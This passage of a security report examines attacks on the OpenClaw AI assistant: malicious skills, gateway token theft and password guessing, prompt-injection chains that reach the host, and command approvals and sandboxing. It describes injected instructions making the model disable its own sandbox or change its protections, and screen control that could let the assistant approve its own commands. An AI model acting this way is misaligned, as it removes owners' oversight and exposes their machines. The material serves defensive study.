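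Moderators also handle appeals. Steinberger reported in spring 2026 that they had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month, and that around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic "suspicious" flag had wrongly marked. Mistaken flags therefore accounted for much of the moderators' work. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from these figures, because Steinberger does not report how many skills received the flag.

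### Whether the screening works

In June, the registry classified 0.3% of skills as malicious, far below the 11.9% Koi found in February. Screening probably lowered the share, as did the addition of tens of thousands of other skills. OpenClaw's dataset also covers only public versions, so it omits skills that moderators had already removed, and the automated system that labels the skills can miss attacks.

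OpenClaw expected the three scanners to agree more than they did. VirusTotal and SkillSpector had 3,286 flagged skills in common, only 9.4% of the skills that either one flagged. All three scanners flagged 468. SkillSpector flagged almost half the registry but only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of them. The 150 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because ClawScan received VirusTotal's result before giving its verdict. OpenClaw attributes the disagreement to each scanner looking for a different kind of risk.

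A "suspicious" label on more than a third of all skills does little to help owners choose. Many useful skills need powers that a thief would also want, such as reading email or using a payment account. Owners who get used to dismissing the warning may also dismiss it for a harmful skill.

Some attacks passed the earlier checks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two, published on 17 May, used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and one of them had a verdict of "Pass". Another contained a file too large for some scanners to process. The security company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but owners could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes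 malicious test skills, most made in less than an hour, that passed ClawHub's checks and those of several other scanners.

Removed skills can also return. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that the registry removed a fake ClawHub tool on 3 February, but a variant with a slightly different name was still active and had nearly 100 installations.

Unit 42 and Trail of Bits both tested the registry as it was before SkillSpector became part of the process in June. OpenClaw's June dataset is the latest registry-wide count available, so there is no comparable measurement of how well the new process has worked in the second half of 2026.

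### Harmful instructions in ordinary language

Code scanners look for known malicious files, dangerous functions or suspicious downloads. The sentence "Send a copy of each invoice to the accounts address" contains none of these. It is harmless if the address belongs to the owner's accountant, but theft if it belongs to the skill's author. An attacker can also phrase the instruction in many ways, so blocking one wording achieves little.

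One of Unit 42's five skills caused harm without any malware. It offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions directed the model to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and always use the list's referral links, which earned the publisher money. Fetching a list and recommending products are normal for such a skill, but the owner received paid promotion as if it were impartial advice.

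A language model can examine the meaning of a skill's text, but the attacker also writes the explanation that the model reads. Trail of Bits found that scanners could accept a false business reason for a dangerous change. Legitimate skills can look just as suspicious. Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a script that loads extra compiled code into another program to get around a restriction in some sandboxes, which an attacker might also do. Cisco's language-model check rated the script a low risk after reading the skill's explanation. A reviewer needs to know who wrote the skill and where it will run to judge such a case.

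Snyk found malicious code patterns in all 76 of its confirmed cases and prompt injection in 91% of them. Attacks written only in ordinary language may have been rare in February, or they may have been harder to confirm.

### Pinned versions, signatures and reading a skill

An owner who pins a skill keeps one chosen version until they decide to change it. Pinning protects them if the author later turns malicious, or if someone hijacks the author's account and publishes an update. It does not make the chosen version safe or cover anything the skill downloads when it runs. The publisher of the financial-advice skill could change its recommendations at any time without releasing a new version. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetched instructions or code from elsewhere in a way that let someone change the skills' behaviour after review.

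A digital signature can show that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer is honest. The ClawHavoc skills came from accounts the attackers controlled, so the attackers could have signed them too. The owner also needs to know whose key it is. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) lists signing as only a proposed step in the registry's process. Cisco's *Skill scanner* can verify signatures, but only if someone has specified a signer to trust.

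A familiar publisher name is weaker evidence than a signature from a known key. Koi found 29 malicious skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own tool.

Reading SKILL.md before installation takes a few minutes and could have stopped the Yahoo Finance attack. The skill required a helper program from an unrelated site, and an owner could have noticed this in the file without understanding code. Scripts are harder to check. In the two backdoored skills Koi found, the attacker had put one harmful line among hundreds of lines of working code, and it ran during an ordinary search. An owner who only read the setup steps or tried the skill to see if it worked would have missed it. Reading a skill's files also doesn't show what a remote server will send later.

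Trail of Bits recommends collections in which a trusted person or organization has reviewed each skill. It advises against public marketplaces if the assistant handles anything sensitive. Owners who follow this advice have fewer skills to choose from and wait longer for new ones. For a simple task, they can write the instructions themselves and avoid relying on an unknown author.

Uninstalling a malicious skill may not end the attack. Unit 42 reports that some early skills posing as automatic updaters created scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attacker after the owner had removed the skill.

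## Flaws in the assistant's own software and its exposure to the network

The gateway accepts instructions from any program that presents the right token or password, so an attacker who can log in to it does not need to publish a skill or mislead the model. Most of the flaws that gave outsiders this access were ordinary programming errors, and OpenClaw's developers fixed many of them in early 2026.

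### What a gateway login controls

OpenClaw's gateway is a WebSocket server, which means that other programs open a lasting connection to it and exchange messages in both directions. The owner's dashboard, command-line tool and phone apps all connect this way. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, a paper from the security company Oasis Security, lists what a client with administrator rights could do in February 2026:

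- give the assistant tasks and read the history of any conversation
- edit the files that hold its memory and character
- change the gateway's settings, schedule jobs and install skills
- send messages through the owner's connected channels
- run commands on connected devices and change the rules for approving them

The gateway left out the values of passwords and keys when a client asked for its settings, and each connected device applied its own command policy. These limits did little to stop an administrator, who could change the devices' policies or have the assistant search the owner's messages for keys. In March, *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* (2026), an entry in GitLab's public database of software flaws, also recorded a way for a logged-in client to skip command approval on a connected device.

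The security company CertiK advises developers to protect the gateway as they would an administrator's interface, instead of treating it as a convenience.

### Why a local address does not keep out the browser

A gateway that listens at the local address accepts connections only from its own machine, so OpenClaw's developers trusted those connections. That was reasonable for the command-line tool and the dashboard, but the owner's browser is also on that machine and runs code from every website the owner has open.

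Browsers normally prevent a script from one site from reading another site's responses unless the other site allows it. This rule, called the same-origin policy, does not cover WebSocket connections. The browser sends the server the address of the site that opened the connection, and the server has to check it before accepting. If the server doesn't check, a script on any web page may be able to connect to a program that can't be reached directly from the internet.

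According to Luz, the danger in February 2026 depended on the browser. Safari blocked such connections when they came from a secure page. Chrome and Edge had begun asking permission before a website contacted the local machine, but the prompt did not yet cover WebSockets. Firefox's prompt did, but by default only for users of its strict tracking protection. Any assistant with a local WebSocket server has the same problem, because the server has to make the check itself.

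GitLab's *GHSA-g55j-c2v4-pjcg* (2026) describes a flaw that let another program on the machine change the gateway's settings without logging in, and use them to run commands with the gateway's authority.

### A token stolen with one click

OpenClaw's dashboard is a web page from which the owner controls the gateway. Before version 2026.1.29, a link to the dashboard could specify the address of the gateway to use. The dashboard saved that address, connected to it immediately and sent the owner's stored access token. An attacker could therefore write a link that made the dashboard send the token to the attacker's server.

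GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, or high. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how the security company found it with an automated code review. Accepting an address, connecting when the page loads and sending a token are each harmless alone, so a reviewer checking them separately could easily have missed the problem.

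A thief could use the stolen token to log in to a gateway on the public internet, but had no way to connect to a local one. depthfirst's researcher got around this with a second flaw. The gateway did not check which website had opened a connection, so a malicious page could use the owner's browser to connect to the local gateway and send it the stolen token.

The token had administrator rights. The researcher used them to switch off command approvals, move commands out of the sandbox and run a command on the machine within moments of the owner's visit to the page. He did not need a flaw in the sandbox, because anyone with the token was allowed to turn the sandbox off.

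Since version 2026.1.29, the dashboard asks the owner to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. depthfirst also advises owners to replace any token they suspect has leaked, because a thief may still hold one stolen before the update. GCVE (2026), another public database, includes a 3 February assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed a proof of concept (a working demonstration) for the flaw but did not record attacks on real users.

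### A website that guessed the password

Four weeks later, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described another route from a web page to the gateway, which the company named ClawJacked (The Hacker News, *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket*, 2026). The attack worked on password-protected gateways without a stolen token, by combining three weaknesses.

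By then the gateway did check which website had opened a connection, but only when the client identified itself as the dashboard or the chat page. A malicious script could avoid the check by claiming to be a different kind of client. If a new device connected from the local machine, the gateway approved it without asking the owner. It also did not limit password guesses from that machine or record failed ones.

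Luz's test script made more than 300 guesses a second from an ordinary browser page. At that speed, trying 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute, and trying 100,000 takes five to six minutes. The gateway's usual limit of ten attempts a minute, with a five-minute lockout for exceeding it, did not apply. Under that limit, the shorter list would have taken nearly 17 hours, and the owner would have had to keep the page open throughout.

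Guessing does not work against a long random token. Even a random string of 12 lower-case letters and digits has about 4.7 × 10^18 possible values, and trying them all at 300 a second would take some 500 million years. Owners who used such a token were safe from ClawJacked, but the dashboard flaw leaked the token itself, whatever its length.

Oasis Security described the attack as needing no user interaction, meaning none beyond visiting the page. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), whose description and fixed version match ClawJacked, calls the issue "serious, but conditional" because the owner has to open a malicious page and the attacker has to guess the password. It rates the flaw 7.5, also high. The lower rating is sensible given the password requirement, though many people choose passwords that appear on lists of common passwords. OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24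 hours of the report.

### Later ways past the login

Password guessing remained possible after the fix. GCVE (2026) records that before version 2026.3.31, an attacker could get around the limit on guesses by sending fake device tokens with them.

Other flaws affected owners who had put a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside connections and passes them on, in front of the gateway. In OpenClaw's "trusted-proxy" mode, the gateway relies on this proxy to identify the user. SOUL.md, a newsletter about OpenClaw, reported in March that a malicious web page could connect through the proxy and inherit the owner's identity (*The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed*, 2026). Version 2026.3.11 fixed this. A separate flaw in the same mode let some clients claim administrator rights in versions before 2026.3.31 (GCVE, 2026).

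According to GitLab's *GHSA-gjm7-hw8f-73rq* (2026), a paired device could also execute code on the gateway's machine, because it could start runs of the assistant without adequate restriction. An attacker who had taken over a paired phone might therefore have reached the owner's home computer.

In May, The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) reported four flaws that the security company Cyera had found and named Claw Chain. Three weakened the sandbox or the command allowlist. The fourth, with a severity of 7.8, was in the gateway, which let clients state whether they were acting for the owner and did not check this against their login. A local program without the owner's rights could therefore take control of the gateway's settings and scheduled jobs. Version 2026.4.22 gives owner and non-owner clients different tokens and determines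 their rights from the token alone.

These flaws stem from different errors, so the only general lesson for owners is to install updates promptly. The developers could draw a broader one from the Claw Chain, trusted-proxy and ClawJacked cases, because in each the gateway accepted something the client claimed about itself.

### Gateways on the public internet

Companies that scan the internet found many exposed OpenClaw gateways in early 2026. Censys identified 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, according to SecurityWeek. The security company SecurityScorecard reported tens of thousands of misconfigured instances in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. AISLE, a security company that looks for flaws in OpenClaw, cites other researchers' count of more than 42,000 instances, 93% of them exploitable through default configurations.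 SOUL.md's March newsletter gave the number as 40,000 in its headline.

Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* points out that reports of exposed instances may refer to different measurements, so these figures should not be read as a doubling between January and March. A scan can count every address that answers like a gateway, only those that let the scanner in without logging in, or only those that appear to run a version with a known flaw. An address that answers is reachable, but it may not accept commands from a stranger or be exploitable.

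| Gateway | Would an internet scan find it? | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Public address, no login | Yes | Only the address |
| Public address, long random token, current version | Yes | A stolen token or an unrepaired flaw |
| Local address, common password, version before 2026.2.25 | No | A visit by the owner to a malicious page |
| Local address, token stored in the dashboard, version before 2026.1.29 | No | A click by the owner on a malicious link |

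A count of reachable gateways therefore includes some that are fairly safe and misses others that an attacker could have taken over through the browser. It also can't be used to estimate the share of all owners who were exposed, because nobody has published a reliable count of installations.

A gateway that strangers can reach carries some risk even when its login works. The Hacker News describes a flaw, found by Eye Security, that let a stranger write text into the log by sending a request to a public gateway. The assistant sometimes read that log to diagnose a problem, so the stranger's text could become an indirect prompt injection. Eye Security did not consider the flaw an instant takeover, because the model still had to act on the text. Version 2026.2.13 fixed it.

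Reports also disagree about whether OpenClaw was open to the network by default. The better evidence indicates that the versions at issue were not. depthfirst, whose exploit affected versions up to 2026.1.24-1, describes a local gateway as the default setup. Luz described the same default in February, before version 2026.2.25, and OpenClaw's documentation did so before version 2.0. The default in the first releases of late 2025 is less certain.

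AISLE writes that OpenClaw moved in January from "open-by-default" to pairing. That change most likely concerned whose messages the assistant would accept, so it does not necessarily conflict with the gateway's default of listening only locally. An assistant with that default can still accept messages from anyone on Telegram. The claim that 93% of exposed machines were vulnerable through default configurations is also hard to reconcile with the default network setting, because a gateway using it would not have appeared in the scan unless something else, such as a reverse proxy, had made it reachable. Most of these owners had probably changed at least one setting, perhaps to use the dashboard from a phone.

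### What 470 advisories cover

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University examined 470 advisories, which came in three waves. A coordinated audit contributed 73 by mid-February, 150 more followed by the end of the month, and 247 came after that. They sorted each advisory by the component that contained the flaw and by the stage of an attack at which someone could use it. For a smaller selection, they compared the code before and after the repair to find the underlying mistake.

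The table shows their counts by component, with an earlier set from February.

| Component | February: advisories | February: share | April: advisories | April: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 21.1% | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels | 35 | 18.4% | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 24.2% | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool calls | 40 | 21.1% | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 17 | 8.9% | 39 | 8.3% |
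| Skills and plugins | 7 | 3.7% | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | 5 | 2.6% | 11 | 2.3% |
| Owner's operating system | 0 | 0% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model | 0 | 0% | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between assistants | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 100% | 470 | 100% |

Some of the paper's later sections still use the February counts. For example, its detailed discussion of the gateway refers to 40 advisories, although the full set contains 121.

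The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high, together 45% of its total. This fits its position in the design, since a flaw in the gateway can give access to everything connected to it, while a flaw in one channel gives access through that channel.

The shares reflect where researchers looked as well as where the flaws were. AISLE claims credit for roughly one in five OpenClaw advisories, so one company's interests could noticeably affect the distribution. One mistaken assumption can also produce many advisories. In the February set, 13 came from channels that checked a name the sender could change. The command policy had a comparable problem in how it interpreted the text of commands.

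Ten more channel advisories in that set concerned webhooks. The service that sends a webhook normally signs it so that the receiver can detect a forgery. Several OpenClaw channels didn't check the signature at all, or skipped the check when a request came through the local machine or a proxy. For Twilio, a telephone and messaging service, this was an option that the documentation described as less secure. As with ClawJacked, the code trusted a sender because the connection was local.

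Another flaw exposed the screen of a sandboxed desktop without requiring a login. Anyone who could reach it over the network could have operated the desktop and gained full control of whatever the owner had given the sandbox access to.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute this repetition to the channels' separate code, since fixing a mistake in one channel didn't fix it in the others. They recommend a single component that every channel has to use. Most of the repairs were small, and several only deleted the code that accepted a weaker form of proof. This suggests that the developers could have avoided the flaws with existing security methods.

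### From a tool call to the host machine

The researchers used the repairs to reconstruct how three flaws, none of them rated critical, combined into one attack.

The attack used a setting that told OpenClaw's software which gateway to contact. The code for outgoing messages accepted any address, including one on the attacker's server. A tool that the model could call had the same weakness, so a prompt injection could make the model supply the attacker's address. The software then connected to that address and sent the gateway's access token in the handshake, so the attacker's server only had to record it.

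The attacker could use the token to log in to the real gateway. The gateway's function for passing commands to connected devices could also change the list of commands that needed no approval, so the attacker could add a program to that list. When the assistant next ran a command, the attacker's program could run with the full authority of the host machine.

Each part looked acceptable to its developers. They assumed that callers of the outgoing-message code were trustworthy, that the tool would receive a sensible address, and that anyone allowed to run commands could also use the device function to decide which commands to allow. After the repairs, the software ignores addresses supplied through the message code, tools can contact only the local gateway or one the owner has configured, and the device function can no longer change approvals. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes the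 first of these flaws and refers to version 2026.2.14, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the flaw's severity as 7.6.

The attacker starts without a token, but the attack works only if the model complies with the injection and the attacker can reach the gateway after stealing the token. No severity score reflects these two conditions. With a local gateway, the attacker could not have used the stolen token without also using something like the browser route that depthfirst found.

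This example is also a reason to install fixes for flaws rated moderate. Each rating covers a single flaw, so an owner who installed only the critical updates might have left every step of the attack in place.

### What counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's developers count a report as a vulnerability if it describes a way past a boundary the software is supposed to enforce, such as a login, a tool policy or a sandbox. They do not count a prompt injection that stays within the assistant's permissions. On 30 April 2026, OpenClaw reported that there had been 1,309 advisories since 10 January. The project had published 535 and closed 746 (57%) as invalid, and the other 28 had neither outcome. Of the 109 advisories marked critical, it had published 14 and closed 95. The 470 advisories in the Texas A&M study are probably among the published ones.

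Steinberger complains that many reports describe the product working as intended. His examples include reports that OpenClaw has a remote code execution flaw because it runs commands, and that someone who already has the access token can misuse it. He writes that fifteen reports a day made it impossible to treat each one as an emergency, and he blames a security industry that rewards people for disclosing flaws rather than fixing them. He has a point about incentives, since AISLE, for one, advertises that it is the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a similar burden on open-source maintainers in general, who have to separate real flaws from the plausible false ones that AI models produce.

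However, the project made these judgements itself, so the 746 closed reports include some that fell outside its definition as well as some that were wrong. OpenClaw has not published how many there were of each.

The case for a wider definition is that a missing security boundary is itself a defect, whatever the developers call it, if ordinary use can predictably end in a takeover of the owner's machine. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a web page and a stranger's script ran on the machine, because the default settings put no boundary between the page and the shell. In line with this definition, Suwansathit and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way of bypassing policy. The security company Endor Labs also counts the model's output among the inputs that software needs to validate, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

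OpenClaw's developers have in practice accepted part of this argument. They published advisories for the Slack descriptions and error-log headers that reached the model in a trusted position. They also fixed a flaw in how the software stored messages sent from one of the assistant's sessions to another. It had stored them as if a user had typed them, so an attacker who influenced the first session could give instructions to the second. The software now records each message's origin and labels it for the model. The developers could fix these flaws by changing how the software presented text to the model, but they have been less willing to call something a vulnerability when the fix would be a stricter default or a less capable assistant.

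OpenClaw's developers are right that possession of a token isn't a flaw, but they decide what the token can be used for. The attack by depthfirst was so damaging because the same token let its holder request commands and switch off the checks on them. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a separate procedure, with a higher standard of proof, for changing approval rules.

The researchers have the stronger argument on defaults. A default is part of the software, and developers can change it for new installations in a single release. Whether a default is labelled a vulnerability also matters, because vulnerability databases and update tools warn people about published advisories. An owner who relies on those warnings will hear about a bug that lets an attacker steal a token, but not about a risky setting that the developers intended.

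The definition can also affect advisories that OpenClaw does publish. GitLab's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026), which concerns a gap in the protection around commands, states that it does not assume a service shared by separate customers. Someone who runs a gateway for people who don't trust one another may therefore face a greater risk than the advisory's rating suggests.

### The Trail of Bits audit

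In September 2026, OpenClaw announced that the security company Trail of Bits had completed a broad audit of its software. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI to give open-source projects access to its engineers and to recent AI models. In its first week, the programme produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects.

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's announcement, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. Two were rated high, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. AI tools helped search for flaws, and people at Trail of Bits reviewed the results. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed all the issues that required action. The latter is a long-term support release for owners who prefer fewer changes.

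The absence of critical findings is encouraging after the spring, when the gateway alone had seven. But comparing the two figures doesn't directly measure improvement, because different people looked for different things over different periods. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it supports OpenClaw and employs its founder. Still, Trail of Bits has been willing to criticize the project, as its tests of ClawHub's screening show.

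The types of flaw may be more informative than their number. Some restrictions applied to the first step of a request but not to later steps. In other cases, the software applied a rule to only one of several internal names for the same thing, or checked one resource and then acted on another. The approval and address flaws from the spring had similar causes, so fixing individual cases had evidently not removed the pattern.

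The audit also found that a long-running task could keep access after the owner had withdrawn it, because the software checked permission only when the task began. On older versions, an owner who removes a person or device should therefore also stop any tasks that person or device started.

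## Command approvals, sandboxes and stored credentials

Even a fully updated gateway can receive a harmful tool call from a model that an attacker has deceived. The owner can limit the damage by requiring approval for commands, allowing only listed commands, or running commands in a sandbox. These controls can work even if nobody notices the deception. If they fail, the damage depends largely on which files, passwords and keys the command can reach.

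### What OpenClaw runs without asking

In May 2026, OpenClaw ran commands on the gateway's machine without asking the owner, unless they had chosen a stricter setting. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gave the same default in late November. The owner can choose from five modes, which OpenClaw's *Permission modes* compares.

| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Any other command | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
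| Deny | Does not run | Does not run | The assistant cannot do tasks that need a command on this machine |
| Allowlist | Runs | Does not run | The owner has to list every useful command in advance |
| Ask | Runs | Waits for the owner | Frequent interruptions |
| Auto | Runs | A second model allows it, refuses it or refers it to the owner | Some interruptions, and extra model calls |
| Full (default) | Runs | Runs | No interruptions in ordinary use |

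In its May guidance, OpenClaw calls the default "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about how the product should feel to use. In September, OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explained that the assistant serves one trusted operator. Sessions that run on OpenAI's Codex software also skip approval prompts by default. OpenClaw's further reason for this is that heartbeats and other unattended runs would otherwise stop at prompts nobody is around to answer.

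Trusting the owner is a weak reason to let an assistant run commands without approval, because a trustworthy owner can ask for a summary of a web page in which the page's author has planted a command. A stronger reason is that an overnight job is much less useful if it has to wait until morning for permission, although nobody is watching at night to notice a harmful command either.

An owner who chooses a stricter mode should have OpenClaw display the effective policy, because several settings contribute to it. If the machine's own approval rules are stricter than the general settings, they normally apply, but a session with full permission can skip them.

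### What an approval covers

On a Mac, the approval panel shows the full command, the folder in which it would run, and the assistant and machine involved. The owner can expand the panel to see which program file the command would start. Invisible characters appear as codes, which makes it harder to hide part of a command. Pressing Return alone does not approve anything, so an owner who is typing when the panel appears is less likely to approve a command by accident. OpenClaw can also send approval prompts to Slack, Telegram or iMessage, but then the approval is only as secure as the messaging account.

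A one-time approval covers that exact request, including its arguments and working folder. OpenClaw also records which program file the command would start and, if that file is writable, a fingerprint of its contents. It refuses to run the command if the program changes before launch. Scripts get similar protection if OpenClaw can identify exactly one local file to check; otherwise, it refuses to run them. But a program may load other files as it runs, and OpenClaw does not claim to track all of them.

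These checks prevent someone from substituting a different command after the owner approves one, but the owner still has to judge the command correctly. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, a prompt would have shown that the assistant was trying to download and run a script, but not what the script did.

An assistant that can control the screen might approve its own requests. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval panels from its own screen-capture tool and refuses mouse and keyboard input from the assistant while a request is pending. These protections do not cover browser automation or other companies' control software. OpenClaw advises owners not to combine approval prompts with unrestricted screen control for a model they don't trust.

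The owner can also choose to always allow a command, which saves permission for the same command and arguments in the same folder. Permissions saved before version 2026.8.1 did not specify a folder, and OpenClaw deactivates them after an upgrade. For a scheduled job, the permission applies only to that job. It lapses if anyone substantively changes the job, even if they later undo the change, so an attacker who rewrites a trusted job does not inherit its permission. By default, a job's permission lasts until the owner revokes it, but the owner can set an expiry period.

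If a command needs approval and nobody can answer, OpenClaw now refuses it by default. The version 2026.5.7 edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed a more permissive default, so owners who turned on prompts around then should check this setting. Scheduled jobs on the gateway's machine send approval requests only to connected approval apps, never to chat channels. If none is connected, the command fails immediately.

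### Approval fatigue and the model reviewer

People who see many harmless prompts may start approving them without reading them. The evidence that OpenClaw's owners do this comes mostly from the developers' experience. OpenClaw's post *Safer Than YOLO* describes the ask mode as "noisy for busy agents", but does not report how many prompts owners receive or how often they approve a harmful one.

Attention is hard to maintain when almost every prompt is harmless. Suppose an owner receives 30 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The owner would see an attack about once every eleven months, after thousands of harmless prompts. Narrower rules would interrupt less often. The rules that Zhao and colleagues tested stopped about 1% of ordinary tool calls, which would mean roughly two prompts a week at 30 calls a day. However, those rules targeted known attacks and cover less than a prompt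 for every unfamiliar command would.

In OpenClaw's auto mode, a model reviews commands that are not on the allowlist, to reduce interruptions. By late May, the reviewer received the command, its arguments, the working folder, the names of environment settings, the machine and an automatic analysis of the command. It could approve a single run of a low-risk command, and it sent anything uncertain to the owner. By November, it could also approve medium-risk commands, and it could refuse a command and tell the assistant why. After three refusals in a row on the gateway's machine, OpenClaw asks a person.

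The reviewer has instructions to treat everything in the command as untrusted, and OpenClaw refers the decision to the owner if the command contains text meant to influence it. But the information OpenClaw lists for the reviewer does not include what the owner asked the assistant to do. A command to upload a folder looks the same whether the owner wanted a backup or an attacker wanted the files, so the reviewer may have to guess. The owner can choose a stronger model for the reviewer than for the assistant, which should help with commands that look dangerous in themselves. OpenClaw has not published an error rate for the reviewer.

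OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer in Codex, which decides on actions that a person would otherwise have to approve, such as writing outside permitted folders or making network requests that the sandbox blocks. The reviewer replaces the person without giving Codex new permissions, and ordinary commands stay inside the sandbox. OpenClaw's auto mode does not add a sandbox, so a command that the reviewer wrongly allows on the gateway's machine runs with the gateway's access. OpenClaw's developers said in the May post that they would consider making auto mode the default for more people, but they had not done so by late November.

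### Lists of permitted commands

A command allowlist can identify a program by name or exact location, and can also restrict its arguments. If a command line combines several commands, each one has to match an entry on the list. The list can stop an unfamiliar program without relying on the owner to notice it. It works best for assistants with a few repetitive tasks.

Judging a command by its text is unreliable because its effect also depends on how the shell interprets it and what is on the machine. OSV's *OpenClaw*, the entry for GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p, records an example in OpenClaw's Mac software. If an owner's allowlist identified a program only by name, a different program with the same name could run without approval. Owners who had kept the default settings were not affected.

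Owners can narrow an entry by specifying the program's location and arguments. They also have to remove any broader entry for the same program, since it would still permit what the narrower one was meant to exclude. On connected devices, an optional setting automatically trusts programs that installed skills refer to. This saves work, but the choice of skills then partly determines which commands are allowed.

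Even a correctly matched program can do harm. A permitted file-copying tool, for example, can copy any file it has access to, including the owner's tax return.

### When the model could change its own protections

OpenClaw has a tool that lets the model change the gateway's settings, so the owner can adjust the assistant by chatting with it. To stop a manipulated model from weakening its own restrictions, the software kept a list of settings that the model could not change, but in April 2026 that list had serious gaps.

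OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), the entry for GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc, lists settings that the protection missed in versions before 2026.4.20, including the sandbox policy, gateway login, file restrictions and the switch that enables plugins. An injected instruction could therefore make the model turn off the sandbox first and request a harmful command later. The first step would not look like an attack, because it only changed a setting. OSV rates the flaw medium (6.0) because the attacker needed a model with access to a tool reserved for the owner's conversations.

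Version 2026.4.20 extended the list of protected settings, but the same approach soon failed again. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that developers had added new settings faster than they updated the list. A deceived model could still change settings that affected command execution, credential forwarding and network connections, and the changes could survive a restart. This second advisory is rated high severity.

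Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule. The model can now change only a short list of settings for its prompts, the model itself and when it responds to mentions in groups. The software rejects every other change before it reaches the gateway. The model can't change a new setting unless a developer adds it to the list, whereas under the old rule it could if a developer forgot to block it.

The permitted changes are less dangerous, but some may still be harmful. For example, if they include switching to a weaker model, a deceived assistant could make itself easier to deceive again. The new rule is most useful for assistants that have a sandbox or lack the command tool, because an unsandboxed command can still edit the settings file directly. For other assistants, the rule mainly blocks the easier way to make the forbidden changes.

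### What OpenClaw's sandbox contains

A sandbox limits what a harmful command can affect if it runs. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, from May 2026, describes how the software can run the command and file tools inside a Docker container, which is a group of processes with its own view of the files and network. The gateway stays outside the container, so a flaw in the gateway or a malicious plugin running within it can still affect the host machine.

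The default container has no network access. Its system files are read-only, and its processes run without administrator rights. It starts with a separate workspace and cannot access the assistant's normal one unless the owner allows it. A downloaded program running in this container could not have reached HiddenLayer's server or edited the assistant's usual memory files.

One setting sandboxes only secondary conversations and leaves the owner's main conversation outside. This suits an owner who is mainly concerned about group members or other contacts, but it does little against web pages and emails that the assistant reads for the owner. OpenClaw's example of a minimal sandbox configuration uses this setting, so an owner who copies the example may get less protection than expected. An owner can instead sandbox every session.

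Ordinary tasks can give owners a reason to loosen the restrictions, since installing a package requires internet access and organizing photographs requires access to the photographs. OpenClaw lets the owner share folders with the container as read-only or writable. It refuses to share several system and credential folders, and it follows any shortcut to the actual folder before checking whether sharing is allowed. A command in the container can still delete or alter the real files in a folder shared as writable.

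OpenClaw also has an "elevated" option that runs commands outside the sandbox. Even when its container has no network, a deceived model can still pass on information through email or chat tools if it has them. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as an imperfect boundary that limits the damage.

### Containers, accounts, virtual machines and separate computers

The owner can also separate the assistant from personal files by running it under a second system account, in a virtual machine or on another computer. The table describes each arrangement when the owner has configured it sensibly.

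| Arrangement | Exposure through folders | Exposure through the network | Exposure through accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container for commands | Every folder the owner shares with it | None by default in OpenClaw; the internet and possibly the home network if the owner enables access | Keys the owner passes in, and logins in a browser the container can control |
| Separate system account | Shared folders, and other files that this account has permission to read | Usually the same networks as the owner, plus services on the same machine | Everything the assistant's system account is logged in to |
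| Virtual machine | Folders shared with the main system | Usually the internet, and often the home network | Everything logged in inside the virtual machine |
| Separate computer | Network drives and synchronized cloud folders | Usually the internet and other devices at home | Everything logged in on that computer |

The arrangements differ in what an attacker must break to escape. A container shares the host's kernel, the central part of its operating system, so a kernel flaw may let an attacker out. A separate system account relies on the same operating system and on correct file permissions. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so escaping usually requires a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. A separate computer has no direct access to the owner's disk, but an attacker on it may be able to reach other devices over the network.

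OpenClaw's container setup keeps the gateway and its credentials on the host, outside the container. Owners who use a virtual machine or separate computer often move the entire assistant there. This keeps personal files on the main computer out of reach, but a harmful command can still read the assistant's own logins because they are on the same system. An owner can combine the two setups by running the gateway in a virtual machine and its commands in a container inside that machine.

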